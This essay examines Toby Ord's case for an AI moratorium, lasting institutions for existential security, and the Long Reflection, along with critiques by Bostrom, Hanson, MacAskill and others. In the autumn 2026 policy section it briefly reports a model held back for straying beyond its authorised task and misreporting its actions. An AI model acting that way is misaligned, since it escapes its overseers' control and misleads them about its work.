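Ord grants that a moratorium could backfire if it came too early, because people might decide that the danger had been exaggerated and refuse to try again when it was real. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, thinks that pausing in 2023 would have been a mistake because the models were too weak to threaten anyone or to help with safety research during the pause. Ord replies that nobody knows the best moment, and that a year or more may pass between calling for a moratorium and getting one. He also suspects, though he says he has no proof, that a moratorium would become easier to keep as investors wrote off their losses and people got used to it.

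Chips could also pile up during the ban, so that progress would jump when it ended. Ord points out that one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. If ASML stopped making these machines, chip output might stop growing. But existing factories would keep producing chips, so the stockpile would still grow, though more slowly.

Finally, many companies might catch up with the leader and wait just below the limit, ready to race. Ord accepts that this could happen and says the rules could be adjusted, but doesn't explain how. The lack of a fixed end date would help a little, since companies couldn't plan a race around one.

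All of this assumes that governments will want an agreement. Ord expects that fear will lead them to want one. In early 2020 he cancelled a book tour because of Covid, and two weeks later everyone could see why. He thinks the danger from AI will become just as obvious as systems approach the threshold, provided they approach it gradually. He recognises that recursive self-improvement could make the approach sudden. The unity that Covid produced also lasted only a few months. That might be long enough to sign a treaty, but a moratorium would have to last longer.

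### Whether there is time

In 2024 Ord expected work on norms, treaties and governance to take decades, but his median date for transformative AI is now 2038. If an institution took twenty years to build, his forecast implies roughly a 60 percent chance that transformative AI would arrive first (author's calculation, from a smooth curve fitted to his median and 80 percent range).

Ord argues that nobody knows whether transformative AI will arrive soon or much later, so different people should prepare for each case. He puts the chance of it arriving within five years at about 20 percent. A project that produced results only after five years would therefore lose about a fifth of its expected value, and could easily be worth doing if it would otherwise achieve ten times as much as a quick one. This is sound advice about careers, but it applies less to a treaty that has to be in place before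 the technology exists.

Ord's median date for transformative AI may also be too late to serve as a deadline, because his forecast allows for the possibility that humanity decides not to build it. Someone negotiating a moratorium needs to know when transformative AI *could* exist if the negotiations failed, and that date must be earlier.

The trend in AI's abilities is not reassuring either. The evaluation group METR measures the length of task, in hours of human work, that AI can complete half the time, and that length has grown exponentially. Ord objects to forecasts from the trend because nobody knows what length of task would correspond to transformative AI. But the faster the growth, the less the exact threshold matters. If the length doubled every four months, for example, raising the threshold from a working year of 2,000 hours to a whole career of 80,000 would delay the forecast date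 by only twenty-one months (author's calculation). Ord argues more convincingly that the trend may measure the wrong thing, since companies can train a model much more easily on tasks with checkable answers than on running a café.

He also said in July that there was little evidence AI could do the harder part of research, where one doesn't know in advance what to try. An OpenAI model had recently disproved a famous conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős by connecting two areas that nobody had linked. Ord was impressed, but noted that AI had yet to show it could pick interesting questions or invent new fields of mathematics. He allowed that this might take only another year or so, so his doubt is a weak reason to count on the later dates in his range.

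### Policy in autumn 2026

OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September and confirmed that safety concerns were the reason (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had done worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorised task and at reporting what it had done, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. In Ord's terms, this was preserving, because the company voluntarily dealt with a present danger. The decision created no lasting safeguard, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

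The United States and China have begun to talk about AI safety. At the White House in September, Xi Jinping urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Donald Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). They nevertheless agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They met again in Shenzhen in November. According to the US treasury secretary, both leaders accepted that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026), and Trump had just rejected global regulation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).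 These steps also belong mainly to preserving, since they might stop an accident from becoming a war but restrict nobody's research. They contribute to protecting by giving the two governments some practice at the kind of agreement Ord wants.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a US bill from Sanders and Casar, is the proposal closest to Ord's. It combines a ban on superintelligence with a pause on other advanced AI, which would last until a new federal agency had rules and reviews in place. The ban has no end date, and the bill would commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban. Individuals who broke the rules could face up to twenty years in prison. In Ord's terms, the pause would help preserve humanity's potential, while the ban and the agency are attempts to protect it. But the bill sets a much lower threshold than Ord would. It covers any system that matches human performance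 across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, and this might include models already on sale.

When the bill appeared in September, Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, judged it unlikely to pass the then Republican-controlled Congress, which had struggled to agree on much milder rules. A central argument against such restrictions is that China would continue developing AI anyway. Sanders accepts that avoiding the most dangerous AI would ultimately require the United States and China to cooperate, and points to the nuclear treaty Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev.

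## Building lasting safeguards without fixing the future too early

Treaties and bans protect humanity only while people keep them in force. Existential security requires institutions that will still work centuries from now, against dangers that nobody has yet imagined. These institutions must also leave later generations free to decide what kind of future they want, but an institution powerful enough to prevent every catastrophe might also be able to take that freedom away.

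### What the institutions would need

People usually learn to manage a risk by trial and error. An aircraft crashes, investigators find the cause, and the next aircraft is safer. An existential catastrophe leaves nobody able to apply the lesson, so protection has to be in place before the first failure. Institutions struggle to learn even from failures they survive. In a March 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord recalls that foot-and-mouth disease escaped from a British high-security laboratory through a leaking pipe, then escaped again two weeks after the laboratory got its licence back.

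In *The Precipice*, Ord wants institutions that have the latest information about coming risks and are able and willing to act decisively. Ord (2022) adds detail in *What kind of institution is needed for existential security?*, an essay for the United Nations' Human Development Report. When another edition of the report carried a longer piece of his, he told the Future of Humanity Institute, where he worked, that the UN had engaged a good deal with individual dangers such as nuclear weapons but less with existential risk as a whole.

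Good information would include forecasts. Nobody can predict future dangers with certainty, but forecasters have become better at calibrating their probabilities, so that events they call 10 percent likely happen about 10 percent of the time. Ord wants the institution to lead in this skill. It would also need the trust of the public and of elites in many countries. He suggests learning from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which tries to summarize the state of the science openly, with input from all nations.

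Humanity's power to protect itself from existential risk depends largely on whether countries can coordinate. Every nation gains from avoiding an existential catastrophe, but the burden of preventing one falls unevenly. Ord told 80,000 Hours that governments have struggled for decades to deal with climate change, with each wanting another to go first and preferring whichever way of counting emissions suits it. A treaty body for biological weapons already exists, but Ord says its entire budget is smaller than that of a typical McDonald's restaurant. He wants it to have more money and to carry out inspections.

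Ord thinks the will to act must be both strong and lasting, because nations don't lightly give up sovereignty. He sees too little of it today, but the Second World War led to the United Nations, and he expects that a new crisis could make strong institutions "move quickly from unthinkable to inevitable". However, UNDP's *A New Uncertainty Complex* (2022), the UN report chapter that contains his essay, says that support for political extremes increases after shocks such as financial crises, and that polarisation reduces trust. A crisis might therefore create the will to build an institution while reducing the trust it needs. *To face down existential risks like climate change and nuclear war*, which reprints much of Ord's essay, objects that trust has to grow upwards from communities and that political elites can't generate it.

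Ord uses national constitutions as a model of lasting commitment. Some have constrained governments for hundreds of years, and they include procedures for amendment in case circumstances change. Their survival shows that people can make rules for distant generations, though not that such rules usually last. Courts and police also enforce national constitutions, and a constitution for humanity would need some equivalent.

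### How much global government

Some early writers on existential risk concluded that safety would require a world government. Ord is wary of the term, and thinks that running the world as one big country could increase existential risk, because a single point of control might bring permanent tyranny or lock in bad values. He guesses that humanity would do better with "the bare minimum of internationally binding constraints", enough to stop people in one or two countries from endangering everyone's future. The institutional changes might range from modest improvements in minor agencies to reform of the UN Security Council or entirely new bodies.

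Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) suggests that the minimum could be very large. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons are hard to make, but if anyone could have built one from common materials, cities might not have lasted long. Bostrom hypothesises that continued invention will eventually produce such a technology, and that civilisation will then almost certainly be devastated unless it has become far better at policing individuals and coordinating states. A general ability to stabilise such a world would require "greatly amplified capacities for preventive policing and global governance". Bostrom presents this as something to weigh against the dangers of surveillance, though critics often read it as a call for universal surveillance.

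How far Ord and Bostrom disagree depends on how many people can cause a catastrophe. Ord's minimum grows as dangerous technology spreads, and he is alarmed by how fast it spreads in biology. Within two years of the breakthroughs in CRISPR gene editing and gene drives, university students were reproducing them in competitions. If a million people could make a pathogen capable of ending civilisation, and one in a million tried each year, the world would face one attempt a year on average, and agreements among governments would not be enough.

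Ord's best reply is to control the few points through which a dangerous project has to pass. Some companies that make DNA to order already check orders for dangerous pathogens, and Ord wants all of them to do so, by law if necessary. Such a rule is strict, but it doesn't require watching everyone else. It works only while people have to order the DNA. If they could make it at home, Ord would face Bostrom's choice between intrusive policing and a very high risk.

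Even narrow powers need someone to decide when to use them. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) mainly criticise Nathan Sears's separate framework of that name, but their concerns also apply to Ord's. They draw on securitisation theory, which studies how leaders win acceptance for exceptional measures by presenting something as a threat to survival. An invasion eventually ends, but a risk can remain forever, so emergency powers based on risk might never lapse. Hobson and Corry also doubt that anyone can speak for humanity as a whole. They warn that in an unequal world, existential security could become "the practices of a global security elite".

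Ord can answer part of this. He imagines humanity as a single agent to work out a sensible order of tasks, and he told 80,000 Hours that people certainly shouldn't take this perspective all the time. Keeping binding constraints to a minimum and letting people amend them would also restrain an elite. But whoever decided what counted as an existential risk would hold much of the power that Hobson and Corry fear. Ord's proposals are too general to show how the world would choose these people or remove them from power.

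Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, use the term "response risk" for the danger that a remedy does more harm than good. They cite the surveillance Bostrom describes, which an authoritarian state could take over. They also object to Ord's order of phases, because people cannot tell which futures are dystopias without some idea of what is valuable, and so can't leave all questions of value to the Long Reflection. Ord's answer, in an interview with the Future of Life Institute, is that for now people only need to avoid the worlds that are "clearly among the worst". That standard is enough to justify preventing extinction, as Cremer and Kemp largely accept, but it doesn't help anyone choose between a safeguard that greatly restricts liberty and one that leaves more risk.

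Cremer and Kemp would put such choices to democratic deliberation. Ord has good reason to agree, since he wants the institution to have the public's trust. Their complaint that *The Precipice* also recommends research on aligned AI instead of measures such as moratoria is out of date, because Ord now favours a moratorium.

### What the Long Reflection asks for

Ord thinks people need only a fairly firm idea of the general kind of future they want, not a finished moral philosophy, before each bold step that might be irreversible. Such steps could include redesigning human biology or settling other galaxies. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reproduces the key passages of *The Precipice*.

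Ord guesses that humanity should spend "centuries (or more)" on the Long Reflection. He expects life and progress in most areas to continue meanwhile, and compares the period to the Renaissance, when intellectual projects ran for several centuries across many fields. Philosophers would need help from scientists, engineers and economists to work out which futures are feasible. MichaelA takes Ord to mean that only some people would work on these questions.

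Ord wants a consensus that people would still accept in a thousand years, and he admits that political debate today is nowhere near good enough to produce one. If some disagreements can't be resolved, he would settle for the best achievable compromise. William MacAskill has imagined giving each of ten billion people an equal share of the universe, perhaps a thousand galaxies each, and letting them trade. He worries that if there is a correct moral view, many owners would miss it.

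MacAskill has suggested that the reflection could last 10,000 years, and once "a million years or something". A longer reflection would require a safer world. Ord puts natural risk at one in 10,000 per century. At that rate, natural risks alone would create about a 1 percent chance of catastrophe over 10,000 years and about a 63 percent chance over a million years. A million-year reflection would therefore require defences against supervolcanoes and other natural hazards, even if human inventions were already perfectly safe.

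Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, warns against relying too much on this later wisdom. He thinks that if thoughtful and compassionate people end up in control, they will probably avoid most terrible futures. He expects more of the suffering to come from futures in which events pass a point of no return before such people can intervene. On this view, people who worry about suffering need to work on it now, rather than just keeping humanity alive and leaving ethics to their descendants.

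### Whether irreversible change can wait

In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker (2020) doubts that humanity could remove existential risk without first making momentous choices. Removing it might require a global government or a single dominant state, and either might be impossible to undo.

In an endnote, Ord writes that the best way to minimise lock-in overall is to lock in a small number of constraints. He would make even these very difficult, but not impossible, to overturn, perhaps by requiring a large supermajority or a long delay. He applies the same reasoning to extinction. Such rules would stop humanity from choosing it carelessly, but would still allow later generations to choose it in the unlikely event that they decided, after long thought, that it would be for the best.

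This answer works for treaties and inspection agencies, which people can remove, but not for any safeguard that can resist removal, such as a superintelligence with fixed values or a police force that can identify every opponent. Stocker's objection is therefore a strong reason to prefer safeguards that people could still remove, even if they are somewhat less effective.

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the idea is far more drastic than its supporters realise. Many small choices push in the same direction, and within a few decades they can change a society so deeply that the changes would be extremely hard to reverse. Cars, for example, reshaped the world in ways that nobody planned and that would be very difficult to undo. Preventing all such change for centuries would take much more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war, and Hanson thinks it really would deserve the name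 "world government". People might grow used to a static world of debate and come to think it ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going for ever.

Most of this applies to a stricter halt than Ord proposes. He would let cities, customs and most technologies keep changing, and would hold back only steps that might fix large parts of humanity's long-term course. But it is hard to tell which steps those are. If doctors learned to stop ageing, each treatment would look like ordinary medicine, yet a society of ageless people might be impossible to reverse. A rule that allowed treatments for Alzheimer's disease but forbade anyone to live past 120 would be very hard to enforce. Ord could accept such changes, even though they would shape the future before the reflection was over, or restrict them and move towards the regime Hanson describes.

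Hanson's point about vetoes applies even to the milder version, because a supermajority rule that prevents rash steps also lets a minority block good ones. Ord told 80,000 Hours that if humanity stayed on a bad path for millions of years but could still turn back, he would call this a failure to achieve its potential, not an existential catastrophe. By that test, endless reflection would be a failure if people were free to leave it, but a form of lock-in if a minority could impose it forever. It might help to vote on each irreversible step separately, and to lower the threshold if a large majority kept supporting the same step over several generations.

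### Thinking well without pressure

Larks, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a protected society might become worse at reasoning. Larks is criticizing the long reflection as MacAskill describes it in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), and reads it as a world with little economic growth, though the book doesn't clearly rule growth out. Hunters who misunderstood their surroundings went hungry, and firms that misjudge their customers lose money. Without such penalties for being wrong, Larks expects more ideas to spread because they are enjoyable or bring status. Once growth stops, people can gain only at one another's expense, so they have more reason to use moral arguments to claim a larger share. Larks also knows of no great advance that resulted from Japan shutting out most of the world for more than two centuries.

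MacAskill hopes that fairly free migration would test societies, because people would move to the ones they preferred. Larks replies that a society can be pleasant because others bear its burdens. MacAskill also suggests that international rules might stop any one country from becoming too populous, but such rules could keep people out of the places where they most wanted to live.

Ord's version avoids some of this by allowing ordinary progress to continue, at least for a few centuries. An economy that grows by 2 percent a year becomes about 380 times larger in 300 years, which is conceivable. In 10,000 years it would become 10^86 times larger, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Settling space wouldn't sustain such growth, because nothing travels faster than light and the volume within reach grows only with the cube of time. Any civilisation that lasts will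 have to learn to think clearly without rapid growth, whether or not it stops to reflect. Larks's argument is mainly an objection to extending the reflection before people have learned to do this, and to making it uniform.

### Letting AI do the reflecting

These timescales assume that humans do most of the thinking. In a 2020 online Q&A, one reader suggested to Ord that aligned AI would make a long reflection unnecessary, because people could reflect much faster with a superintelligence's help. Most of the reflection on values would then have to come before anyone built the system. Another reader asked whether avoiding a misaligned AI might itself force humanity to commit to some values early.

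Ord does not seem to have replied directly. When 80,000 Hours asked him about the Long Reflection that March, he discussed tribal politics and moral disagreement but did not mention AI. The moratorium he now favours would at least postpone the problem. In *The Precipice*, he also acknowledges that some ethical questions may be too urgent to leave until after existential security. If a moratorium failed, the question of what values a superintelligence should have would surely be one of them.

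In a 2018 interview that MichaelA quotes, MacAskill said it would be "quite a reckless thing" to tell obedient AI systems to work out what is right and then do it. He thought the systems should instead supply arguments, and perhaps new moral experiences, while humans make the judgments. Decisions might then pass gradually to AI, possibly over a very long time.

Some researchers now think the reflection could take only weeks if many very fast AI systems did most of the work. To fit 10,000 years of thought into ten weeks, these systems would need to work about 52,000 times as fast as the people they replaced. Even if they could, Ord's standard also requires people to agree on the answers, and billions of people can't absorb and test a new moral outlook in ten weeks.

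Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI and philosophy, doubts that AI systems will automatically become good at philosophy as their other abilities improve. A system might faithfully follow its users' intentions and still reason badly about ethics. Its users might not notice, because they have no agreed way to check a moral conclusion as they can check a mathematical proof. Ord later told 80,000 Hours that language models can often answer even advanced questions in moral philosophy correctly, or at least show knowledge of what people think. For the reflection, they would also have to find mistakes that almost everybody shares. Aristotle defended slavery despite thinking seriously about ethics, and a model trained only on his contemporaries' writings might have defended it skillfully.

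### Viatopia

In *Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill treats a near-best future as fragile, so survival alone would not secure it. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he recommends a broader goal, "viatopia", an intermediate state of society on course for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. The Long Reflection is one form viatopia could take, but a society might also reach viatopia without a single long period of debate.

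MacAskill contrasts viatopia with utopia, which requires people to already know the destination, and with solving urgent problems one at a time. He thinks the piecemeal approach gives too little guidance on whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security. His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes material abundance, very low catastrophic risk, a wide range of futures still open, and public debate in which better arguments win over time.

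Viatopia is easier to combine with advanced AI than a reflection lasting thousands of years, but it's much less definite. *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, a summary of a 2026 interview, lists open questions including how widely to distribute power, whether humans, AIs or future generations should hold it, and when to make major decisions. MacAskill also wants viatopia to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn its structures. Ord wants much the same of his constitution for humanity, but neither has yet worked out how hard these arrangements should be to change.
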